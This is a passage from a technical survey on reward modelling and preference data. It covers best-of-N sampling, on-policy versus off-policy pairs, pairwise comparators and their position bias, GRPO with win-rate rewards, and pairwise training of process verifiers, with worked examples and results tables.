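| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 16% | 29% |

In the second and fourth rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The two studies agree if what matters is how well authorship predicts the label. Authorship predicts it perfectly when one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one. It predicts the label less well when a judge picks both responses from a pool written by several models, and not at all when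 both come from the same model.

The safety result has other possible explanations. When the model's own response is always rejected, training also penalises the refusals it was already getting right. Wang and colleagues looked for the cue on a similar dataset, which paired human-chosen responses with the model's own. The compliance rate was 51% originally, 49% after they matched the lengths of the responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched relevance. The cue, if there was one, was subtler than these. On general benchmarks, the source of the pairs made little difference.

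A reward model's bias towards responses from a particular source can also come from the language model it was built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model. Reward models whose preference data included responses from a given model family favoured that family more strongly.

### Chosen responses made by editing rejected ones

Some developers produce the chosen response by correcting the rejected one. The two responses are then no longer independent, and the log ratio can give the wrong answer.

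Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are short and half are long. An editor adds a safety warning to each, and a judge comparing each answer with its edited version prefers the edited one 80% of the time. The margin for the warning should be $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and the Bradley-Terry loss recovers it. But short answers with the warning make up 40% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, and for short answers without it the figures are reversed. If we score each response by the log ratio of these two shares, the margin is $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The log ratio would give the right margin only if any chosen response could have been compared with any rejected one, but the judge compared each answer only with its own edited version.

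Editing can also produce preferences that no scores can match. If an answer is edited twice, and the judge prefers the later version 80% of the time in every comparison, the score gaps cannot add up, as in the earlier chain of three candidates. Pukdee and colleagues mention editing as a case where the Bradley-Terry model may be unsuitable. They also note that it is difficult to test for independence when the data are texts.

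The two versions in an edited pair share a topic, a tone and most of their wording, so the reward model can't use these as shortcuts, as it can with independent pairs. But the editor's habits still distinguish the two versions, and the model may learn to reward signs of editing.

### Best-of-N preference data

A common way to make preference data is to sample N responses from one base distribution and have a judge choose the best. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. When N is 2, this is the ordinary comparison of two samples.

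Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data when the judge never makes a mistake. They began with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base distribution, so the log ratio applies exactly. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it is strictly worse. The best of N is $y$ if all N responses are no better than $y$ but not all of them are strictly worse. The learned score is therefore

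$$r(y)=\log\frac{F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the chance of sampling $y$. For ten equally likely quality levels, with 10 the best, the scores are:

| Quality level | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −1.00 | −8.8 |
| 1 | −2.3 | −6.9 | −34.5 |

The scores rank the levels correctly for every N, but the gaps between them come from the sampling procedure. The scores would be the same whether level 10 was barely better than level 9 or far better, because the judge only picks the best response. Changing N also changes how far policy optimisation moves the model. If the developer trains the base model on the N = 4 scores with β at 1, the optimal policy produces each response as often as best-of-4 sampling would return it, so the share of level 10 rises from 10% to 34%. With the N = 16 scores, it rises to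 81%.

In practice, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same N samples, so they are not independent, and a better response never loses to a worse one. The scores therefore stay finite only if the developer limits the network or the training time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a suitably bounded class of models, the learned margins approach those of the simplified version as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst.

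### Why a larger N widens margins but thins out comparisons

Each additional candidate widens the margin between two responses by roughly $\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$, which is about 1.6 between levels 5 and 1. Wider margins make the order easier to learn.

The drawback of a large N is that it concentrates the data on a few comparisons. In the ten-level example, both responses come from levels 1 to 5 in 11% of pairs at N = 2, 2.8% at N = 4, and about one in 147,000 at N = 16. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would probably contain no such pair at N = 16, although the target margin between levels 5 and 1 is 25.7. Levels 1 and 5 both appear as rejected responses against level 10, but they lose almost every time, so these pairs give little evidence about which of the two is better.

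This loss of coverage lowers connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs constrain the scores that matter in use. For best-of-N data, the accuracy bound also divides the penalty for estimation error by $N^2$. Doubling N would therefore cut the penalty to a quarter if connectivity stayed the same, but connectivity tends to fall. The wider margins from a larger N are usually worth having when there are few pairs, because the penalty is then large, but the gain is small when there are many.

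Pukdee and colleagues saw this reversal in their synthetic setting of 16 items. With few pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

The reversal didn't appear on real text. The researchers sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used an existing reward model as the judge, and trained a linear head on fixed representations. A larger N improved accuracy when there were few pairs. With many pairs, smaller values of N matched the larger ones but did not surpass them. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2. Choosing the worst response as the rejected one worked better than choosing a random one when there were few pairs, and about equally well otherwise. The researchers suggest that coverage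 matters less on real text because test pairs aren't spread evenly over all possible responses.

They recommend a large N when labels are expensive and a small N when generating text is the main cost. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 required 32,768 generated responses and the 8,192 pairs at N = 2 only 16,384, which supports the advice about generation. Whether the advice about labels holds depends on what counts as a label. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Counted this way, the 2,048 pairs took 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2. A large N saves labour only if a judge can pick the best of many at a glance, which may be possible with images but rarely with long texts.

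### Changing which responses the base model offers

Developers can also widen particular margins by changing the base distribution. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when the base model often generates responses whose quality falls between theirs. Pukdee and colleagues call the probability of such responses the between mass.

Suppose level 1 is a harmful answer and level 4 is an acceptable one. With ten equally likely levels and N = 4, the margin between them is 5.2. If the developer doubles the relative frequency of levels 2 and 3, the margin rises to 6.5, but if the developer doubles that of levels 9 and 10 instead, it stays at 5.2.

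To test this on real data, the researchers made responses in a chosen band of quality more or less common before sampling four candidates for each pair. They trained reward models on 512 pairs per dataset. On safety data, adding responses from around the 15th percentile of quality gave the clearest improvement, while adding responses from around the 85th considerably reduced accuracy. This fits the theory, because mediocre answers lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

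On school mathematics problems, removing responses from the middle of the range helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt. On general instructions, adding middle or high-scoring responses lowered accuracy and removing them raised it. Pukdee and colleagues interpret both patterns as support for their theory. The base model was already good at the mathematics problems, so adding strong answers left less probability between the plausible wrong solutions and the correct ones. They argue that on the general instructions, the probability needed to be spread out.

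These explanations are plausible, but they depend on where the base model's responses happened to fall. Without that information, a developer could not have used the theory to decide which band to change. The mathematics test was also selective, because it included only problems where the judge scored the correct answer at least 2 points above the wrong one.

### Easy and hard rejected responses

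A rejected response is easy if it is obviously bad and hard if it is nearly good enough to be chosen. In their earlier paper on pairwise data, Pukdee and colleagues varied this difficulty in the synthetic setting while keeping the true scores fixed. They sampled rejected items with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*(y)}$, where $r^*$ is the true score and $\alpha$ ran from −16 to 16. Negative values of $\alpha$ favour low-scoring items, positive values favour high-scoring ones, and zero samples all items equally. Both extremes produced low connectivity and poor accuracy.

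The reason lies partly in how the experiment sampled the chosen item in each pair. Keeping the true scores as the correct target required sampling chosen items in proportion to $e^{r^*(y)}$ times their chance of being rejected. At α = −16, the exponent for chosen items is −15, so nearly all comparisons are between two bad items. At α = 16, nearly all are between two good ones. The experiment didn't test pairs of an excellent answer and a terrible one, which is what "easy" usually means in everyday use.

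The researchers searched for the rejected distribution with the highest connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when the true margins were already large. When the margins were small, no choice of rejected items helped enough.

DPO also seems to work best when the rejected responses are poor but not the worst available. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built 21 datasets by choosing responses from different parts of each prompt's reward distribution. The rejected responses that worked best were about two standard deviations below the average, where roughly 2% of responses would be worse if rewards follow a bell curve. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most and that of the rejected ones much less. DPO trains the model to write responses like the chosen ones, so their absolute quality has a direct effect. The finding may not carry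 over to a separate reward model, which learns only from the difference between the two responses.

### The policy's own responses or someone else's

On-policy data consists of responses from the current policy, while off-policy data comes from other models, people or an older version of the policy. On-policy pairs contain the kind of text the reward model will have to score, with no features that come from a different author. But if the policy is weak, all its responses may be poor.

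*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data using DPO. One reward model labelled all the pairs, so only the source of the responses differed. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's response to a strong reference model's, adjusted for length.

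| Starting model | Before training | After off-policy data | After on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, lightly trained | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B after a round of off-policy data | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

In the Zephyr rows, the source of responses that raises the score most changes as the model improves. Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied examples, and that a better one needs high-quality examples. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama responses raised the score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. In the second round, the Llama responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's. Zephyr's own responses raised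 it by 12.5 points in the second round, so quality was not the only advantage of on-policy data.

The researchers also propose comparing the policy's responses with off-policy responses to the same prompts, then training on whichever source wins more often. For three models at three stages each, this rule picked the better source in eight of nine cases, though some of the differences for Phi-2 were too small to mean much.

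*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same split. A lightly trained Mistral model learned more from the responses of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it learned more from their own. The researchers then had the larger model write the first two, four or eight tokens of a response and the policy write the rest. This raised the responses' rewards while keeping most of the text in the policy's style. Training on these mixed responses worked better than training on either source alone.

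All these experiments used DPO and measured the trained policy. A reward model that developers keep and reuse also has to score outputs the policy generates later, which gives on-policy data a further advantage.

### Refreshing the reward model on the policy's outputs

As the policy changes, researchers can keep the reward model up to date by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Stiennon and colleagues did. But human comparisons are expensive, so some researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without new labels.

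*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method named SAVE, which gives the reward model a second output that predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. At every training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. SAVE discards responses that score close to the predicted average and treats those above it as good and those below it as bad. It then trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart, and uses the updated scores to train the policy.

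The initial reward model averaged 76.0% accuracy on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this to 77.3%, and further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4%. When the researchers froze the policy, so that its responses stopped changing, SAVE reached only 76.5%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave 76.1%. The researchers suggest that this pairing forces the scores apart even when both responses are equally good. A new policy trained on the improved reward model won 54.2% of its comparisons with a reference model, against 51.7% for a policy trained on the initial one. R2M, a related method that feeds the policy's internal representations into the reward model, reached 52.0%.

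The gains are small, and SAVE's labels come from the reward model it is training, so they contain no new information about what people prefer. Wang and colleagues argue that policy optimisation is useful because it leads the policy to responses that the reward model misjudges. But if the reward model confidently overrates a response, SAVE will label that response as good and strengthen the mistake. New human comparisons on the same responses could correct it.

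### The same problem in search and recommendation

Online shops rank a known list, but the method of choosing candidates shapes what their models learn too. A shop with a million products can't run its most accurate ranking model on all of them for each search, so a fast first stage picks a few hundred and the slower model ranks those.

Shops have many records of what customers bought but few of what they considered and rejected. Developers therefore often use negative sampling, which means drawing products from the catalogue and treating them as rejected. Because the purchased and sampled products come from separate draws, the log ratio applies. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a model to tell real data from artificial noise.

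Suppose 10% of customers who search for "wine stain" buy a popular stain remover and 1% buy a specialist soap. If the sampler draws products in proportion to their overall sales, it might pick the stain remover 2% of the time and the soap 0.1%. The stain remover's score is $\ln(0.10/0.02) = \ln 5$, or 1.61, and the soap's is $\ln(0.01/0.001) = \ln 10$, or 2.30, so the soap ranks first although a tenth as many customers buy it. The shop can fix this by adding the logarithm of each product's sampling probability to its score. The result is the logarithm of the product's share of purchases.

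The same correction would not fix the laundry company's dataset of strong and weak chatbots. Adding $\log p_-(y)$ to the score leaves $\log p_+(y)$, which rewards whatever the strong chatbot is likely to write, including the sign-off.

Negative sampling also produces easy and hard cases. A garden hose is an easy negative for a search about wine stains, and a model trained only on such examples learns little about which stain remover is best. Products that the first stage selected and the customer ignored are harder negatives, but the customer would have liked some of them and never noticed them. Developers therefore often mix the two kinds.

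Selection bias arises because a shop records reactions only to the products it showed. If the first stage never selects a product, the ranking model has no direct evidence about it. If the shop changes the first stage, the ranking model may receive such products and score them inaccurately. One remedy is to weight each record by one divided by the chance that the shop showed the product, so a record of a product shown in one search out of ten counts ten times. This works only for products that had some chance of appearing, so some systems show a few products at random.

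The candidates used to train a reward model are sampled from the base distribution, so judges almost never see responses that are very unlikely under it. Policy optimisation then changes the distribution of candidates at every step. A shop can show every product in its catalogue occasionally, but a language model developer can't list every possible response and must keep collecting comparisons of responses like those the policy now produces.

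## Comparing candidates side by side versus scoring each alone

Most of the reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they score one response at a time. A comparator takes two or more responses to the same prompt together and picks the best one. The two-response model that Munos and colleagues proposed for Nash learning is a comparator, and so is a person choosing between two answers.

Some comparators output the log-odds that one response beats the other (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*). Many recent ones are language models that write a critique of both responses before giving a verdict, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call generative reward models in *EnGRICH*. A language model can also reason about one response alone and then score it, so developers can choose separately whether the model reasons and whether it sees another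 response.

In the wine-stain example, a comparator that receives answers A and B together can detect that B's four paragraphs contain the same four steps as A. A scalar model has to score B without access to A. But a comparator judges only one pair at a time, so ranking a list requires a plan for which pairs to compare.

### Four schedules for sixteen candidates

Suppose the laundry chatbot writes sixteen answers to a question. A scalar model ranks them with sixteen evaluations. A comparator can use any of these schedules:

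| Schedule | Comparisons for N candidates | For N = 16 | Rounds if comparisons run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running champion | N − 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 15 | 4 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 1 |
| Four random opponents each | 2N | 32 | 1 |

The running-champion method compares the first two answers, keeps the winner, and compares it with each remaining answer in turn. A knockout tournament eliminates half the remaining answers in each round. If the comparator judges every pair, the answer with the most wins ranks first. If it compares each answer with only a few random opponents, some answers face stronger opponents than others, so the developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results instead of counting wins.

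The schedules that use fewer comparisons are less reliable. Suppose the comparator picks the best answer over any rival 80% of the time, with independent errors. To win the knockout, the best answer must win four comparisons, which happens 41% of the time. Under the running-champion schedule, it wins 80% of the time if it enters last, 3.5% if it enters first, and 24% on average over random orders. With all pairs, it gets the most wins about three-quarters of the time if the other fifteen answers are evenly matched.

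### OpenDeepThink

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise comparisons to choose among solutions to competitive programming problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs for each problem and also compared them. Each program was paired with four random opponents, which took 40 comparisons instead of the 190 needed for all pairs. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side and adding a small penalty on large scores.

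The system then discarded the bottom quarter and had the language model rewrite the other fifteen programs, using the criticisms it had written while comparing them. It also kept the original versions of the top five, which restored the total to 20. After three generations, it matched each program against ten others in a final round of 100 comparisons. The process took about 285 model calls per problem.

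The researchers tested it on 192 problems and counted a problem as hard if at most 35% of the initial programs passed the official tests.

| Program submitted | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the first 20 | 61% | 11% |
| Top Bradley-Terry score among the first 20 | 72% | 23% |
| Perfect choice from the first 20 | 83% | 50% |
| Top score after three generations | 83% | 50% |

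On hard problems, the first set of comparisons picked a correct program in less than half the cases where one was available. Zhou and colleagues attribute 25 points of the 39-point gain on hard problems to rewriting and 14 to selection. Using 73 of the problems, they also estimated that Gemini's rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 2851 to 3256, but this gain also combines rewriting with selection.

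The method did worse where answers are harder to check. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two generations. It rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. Most of these groups are tiny, and the humanities and social sciences drop was two questions out of eight. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies the comparator's judgment where it is reliable and its errors where it is not.

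### Verdicts that depend on the order of presentation

A pairwise comparator receives one response before the other, and swapping their order can reverse its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this on 1,120 pairs of answers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on two sets of pairs, JudgeBench and MT-Bench.

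| Comparator | Pairs | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Feng and colleagues' pairs | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Feng and colleagues' pairs | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Feng and colleagues' pairs | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench / MT-Bench | 50% / 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench / MT-Bench | 40% / 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench / MT-Bench | 37% / 17% |
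| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench / MT-Bench | 31% / 17% |

Random variation might explain some of Feng and colleagues' figures, but not Shaik and colleagues'. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47. Similarly, one judge of edited images in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% when the researchers asked again in the same order.

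The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases where a model judged summaries by their position instead of their content. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 of 908 cases and the first in one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second, in 273 of 329 cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a model's bias once and apply the same correction to every task.

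Adding a constant $b$ to the Bradley-Terry margin gives a simple model of the effect:

$$P(\text{first shown wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + b).$$

Suppose $b$ is 1 and one answer is better than another by 0.5. The better answer wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. With a margin of 3, it would usually win in either position. Order effects should therefore matter most for close pairs, which are typical when one language model writes all the candidates. Feng and colleagues found about 200% more inconsistency when one model wrote all six answers to a question than when six models of different strength did. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs.

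The order of the candidates may hardly matter when one is clearly stronger. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a pair of Google models of different sizes, and the same model won all ten runs overall in either order. The study did not test order effects on near-ties at scale.

### Correcting for order

The standard fix is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. In the example with $b = 1$, the better answer's average win rate is 60%, close to the 62% it would have without any bias. Averaging the log-odds, 1.5 and −0.5, recovers the margin of 0.5 exactly if the bias is the same for every pair. Judging both orders doubles the number of comparisons, to 30 for a knockout of sixteen and 240 for all pairs.

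Some developers count a win only if the judge picks the same candidate in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this removes the unstable pairs without resolving them. The judge that reversed 60.9% of its verdicts would leave a winner in only about 39% of pairs. Discarding the unstable verdicts may still be sensible. Shaik and colleagues found that the original verdict matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where it stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it changed, which is little better than guessing.

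Randomising the order, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes less compute. It stops the bias from favouring particular candidates but leaves it in the results as noise. Shaik and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activations during the first judgment to predict which verdicts would flip if the order were reversed. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, their predictor rated the first as more likely to flip 62–85% of the time on JudgeBench. A developer could use such a predictor to choose which pairs to judge twice, although the researchers did not measure how much compute this would save.

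Search engines have long had a similar problem with clicks, because users look at the top result more often than the fifth, so it attracts more clicks even if both are equally useful. Suppose 30% of the people who look at a result find it useful and click on it, and everyone looks at the first position but only one in five looks at the fifth. The result gets clicks from 30% of users when it is first and 6% when it is fifth. Dividing the click rate by the chance that a user looks at that position gives 30% in both cases. Because the search engine controls the order of a known list, it can estimate those chances by randomly swapping results in a small share of searches.

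### When the schedule decides the winner

The schedule can favour some answers even when the order within each pair is randomised. Suppose all sixteen answers are equally good and the comparator picks at random. With a running champion, where the winner of each comparison faces the next answer, the last answer to enter wins half the time, while the first wins on average once in 32,768 tournaments. Shuffling the entry order gives every answer the same chance, but the winner is still random.

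Unlike a scalar model's scores, pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, either because of errors or because the preferences they reflect are cyclic. If the comparator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the running champion is always whichever of the three enters last, and comparing all pairs gives a three-way tie.

Feng and colleagues measured this inconsistency by counting how many verdicts on six answers would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Human judges' verdicts needed an average of 6.5 changes on the harder questions, and 33% of their pairwise verdicts were unstable, so replacing the language model with people doesn't solve the problem. Asking the models to write their own grading criteria first reduced unstable verdicts by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%.

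### Finding a rival during training

A pairwise model can rank a fixed list by comparing the candidates with each other. Policy optimisation needs a reward for each new response, and to get one from a pairwise model, the developer must supply something to compare the response with.

The usual solution is to compare the policy's responses with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, already samples a group of responses to each prompt and trains the policy towards those that score above the group's average. A comparator can judge pairs within this group, and each response's win rate can serve as its reward. *IRPM* (2026) notes that the computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the group size. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons per prompt, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, while a scalar model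 needs eight evaluations.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, reduce the number of judgments by splitting the group into random pairs. They judge each pair in both orders, so a group of eight needs only eight judgments, and they drop pairs with conflicting verdicts. But each response is compared with only one other, so a good response paired with a better one counts as a loser.

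*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns tournament results into rewards. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that searches the web, writes eight research reports for each prompt. In one version, a larger language model judges a seven-comparison knockout, and a report earns a point for each win. The researchers repeat the knockout several times with new random pairings, then rescale the points so that the highest-scoring report gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0. In another version, the judge picks the best two of every four reports.

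After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 on a research benchmark, versus 50.6 for comparing all pairs and 50.7 for the best method that scored each report alone. The untrained model scored 32.1. The tournament's advantage is less certain than it appears, because 55.1 was the best of ten settings and the results were erratic. Repeating the knockout three times gave 47.8, and four times gave 55.0. The average over all ten settings was 51.8, about one point above the alternatives. The same language model was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, which could favour policies that had learned its preferences.

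A third option is to compare each response with a fixed reference answer, such as one from a stronger chatbot. Sixteen responses then need sixteen comparisons, and the win rate shows whether the policy is improving. But the comparisons become uninformative once the policy is much better than the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, responses that score four and five points above the reference win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so the win rate barely separates them.

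### What a reward relative to the group trains

A win rate within a group measures only how a response compares with the others sampled alongside it. The average win rate in any group is one half, however good or bad the responses are. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the reward curve can't show whether training has converged, and they judge progress by outside tests.

Responses also affect each other's rewards, since a win for one is a loss for another. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO optimises in this case. They prove that with K responses per group, the expected update favours a response according to its own expected reward minus $1/(K-1)$ times the total expected reward of its groupmates. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats another sample from the policy. If the reward is the win rate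 against the group, the groupmates' total reward is $1-w(y)$ plus a constant, so the update favours responses according to

$$w(y)-\frac{1-w(y)}{K-1}=\frac{K}{K-1}\,w(y)-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect. Group size therefore changes only the size of the training step, by a factor of 2 for pairs and 8/7 for groups of eight. The quantity $w(y)$ is a Borda score computed against the policy's own responses, which change as the policy learns. Training settles only when no response beats the policy's typical output, which is also the aim of Nash learning. If preferences are cyclic, the policy may circle without settling, because the update no longer increases any fixed objective.

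GRPO works well with win rates but can weaken or cancel other rewards that depend on the group. Suppose the laundry company adds a bonus for answers that differ from each other, and the chatbot writes two answers per question. Both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the group average removes it completely. Gao and colleagues show that such a bonus keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

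They tested this on survey questions, rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model for matching the spread of human opinion. With two samples per question, GRPO pushed the model towards the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward, and lowered the error to 0.08. This correction would be useless for win rates, because a group's average win rate is always one half and no response can change it. Developers who combine win rates with a diversity bonus, as Cao and colleagues do, may therefore need to handle the two parts differently.

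### Evidence on comparators and scalar models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro judges programs more accurately by comparing two than by judging each alone. They used 500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. When the model compared the two programs, it identified the correct one 86% of the time. When it judged each program alone, it got both right in 59% of pairs, mainly because it accepted 38% of the incorrect programs. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts ties as failures. The model gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs, and breaking those ties with a coin flip would raise the 59% to about 79%.

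Scoring candidates separately can also work about as well as comparing them if each one is judged many times. On the hard problems, judging each of the first 20 programs 14 times led to a correct choice 26% of the time, compared with 23% for Bradley-Terry scores from 40 comparisons, but it took seven times as many judgments. In a stronger test, the baseline revised its programs six times, so its candidates were nearly as good as OpenDeepThink's. It then chose a correct program 41% of the time, against 50% for OpenDeepThink, with a similar total number of model calls.

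The results look different when developers train smaller models to predict human preferences. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) compared scalar models with comparators that reason before choosing. They averaged the comparators' accuracy over both orders of each pair, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Starting model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
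|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning comparator trained with GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| RM-R1, a published reasoning comparator | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning scalar model (BTPO) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |
| Plain scalar model | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning scalar model (BTPO) | Llama-3.2-3B | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Even the plain scalar model, built on a smaller language model, beat both comparators on every task. A comparator without reasoning sometimes beat the plain scalar model on helpfulness and harmlessness, but was consistently worse on the other two tasks.

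In BTPO, the researchers' own method, the model writes its reasoning about each response separately, and its probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this response good?" is the score. BTPO trains these scores with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which gives more weight to pairs that the model currently gets wrong. Removing that weighting lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%. This suggests that the usual reinforcement learning objective, which rewards a correct final choice, is a large part of the comparators' problem.

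Li and colleagues identify a related weakness. A comparator has only two possible verdicts, so it can choose correctly after a bad critique, and training then reinforces that critique. They trained a 12-billion-parameter comparator with an additional reward for critiques that covered the right points. With this reward, 17% of its correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without it. Its accuracy on one preference test was 77.7% with the reward and 76.7% without. Their controlled comparisons did not include a scalar model.

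The poor results for trained comparators come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Trouble with the required output format doesn't seem to explain them, because RM-R1 had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and further fine-tuning on the researchers' own data raised its accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, compared programs well without extra training. A developer with a strong language model and a short list therefore has good reason to use the model as a comparator, while one training a small reward model from preference pairs should probably start with a scalar model.

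### Training on pairs, then scoring alone

A model can learn from comparisons and still score candidates one at a time. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), using verifiers that score each step of a mathematical solution. Developers usually train these verifiers pointwise, labelling each step as correct or incorrect. In a widely used dataset, 73.1% of the steps but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are correct, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Verifiers trained on such data tend to accept plausible mistakes.

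The researchers instead paired a correct next step with an incorrect one after the same partial solution, and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their full method, PRISM, added harder pairs in which the wrong step came from later in the same solution, so it was relevant but premature. PRISM also introduced difficult pairs gradually.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
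| Original verifier, trained pointwise | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pointwise training with the extra examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise training on 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra examples helped little with pointwise training, so the pairwise loss seems to matter. PRISM also rejects more correct steps. A stricter threshold on the original verifier would have a similar effect, but PRISM still offered the better trade-off across a range of thresholds.

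Accepting wrong solutions is particularly harmful in best-of-N selection. Suppose half of a chatbot's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct solution but also 69% of the wrong ones. A solution picked at random from those accepted is correct 59% of the time, however many the chatbot writes. If the verifier accepted only 47% of the wrong ones, this would rise to 68%.

When the researchers used the verifiers to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PRISM raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 31.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy on a harder set rose from 14.2% to 15.8%, but it fell slightly on two others, from 6.3% to 5.9% and from 5.0% to 4.0%. PRISM scores each step without comparing it with another, so using it in policy optimisation takes no more compute than using the original verifier.

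## Length, style and other shortcuts in both settings

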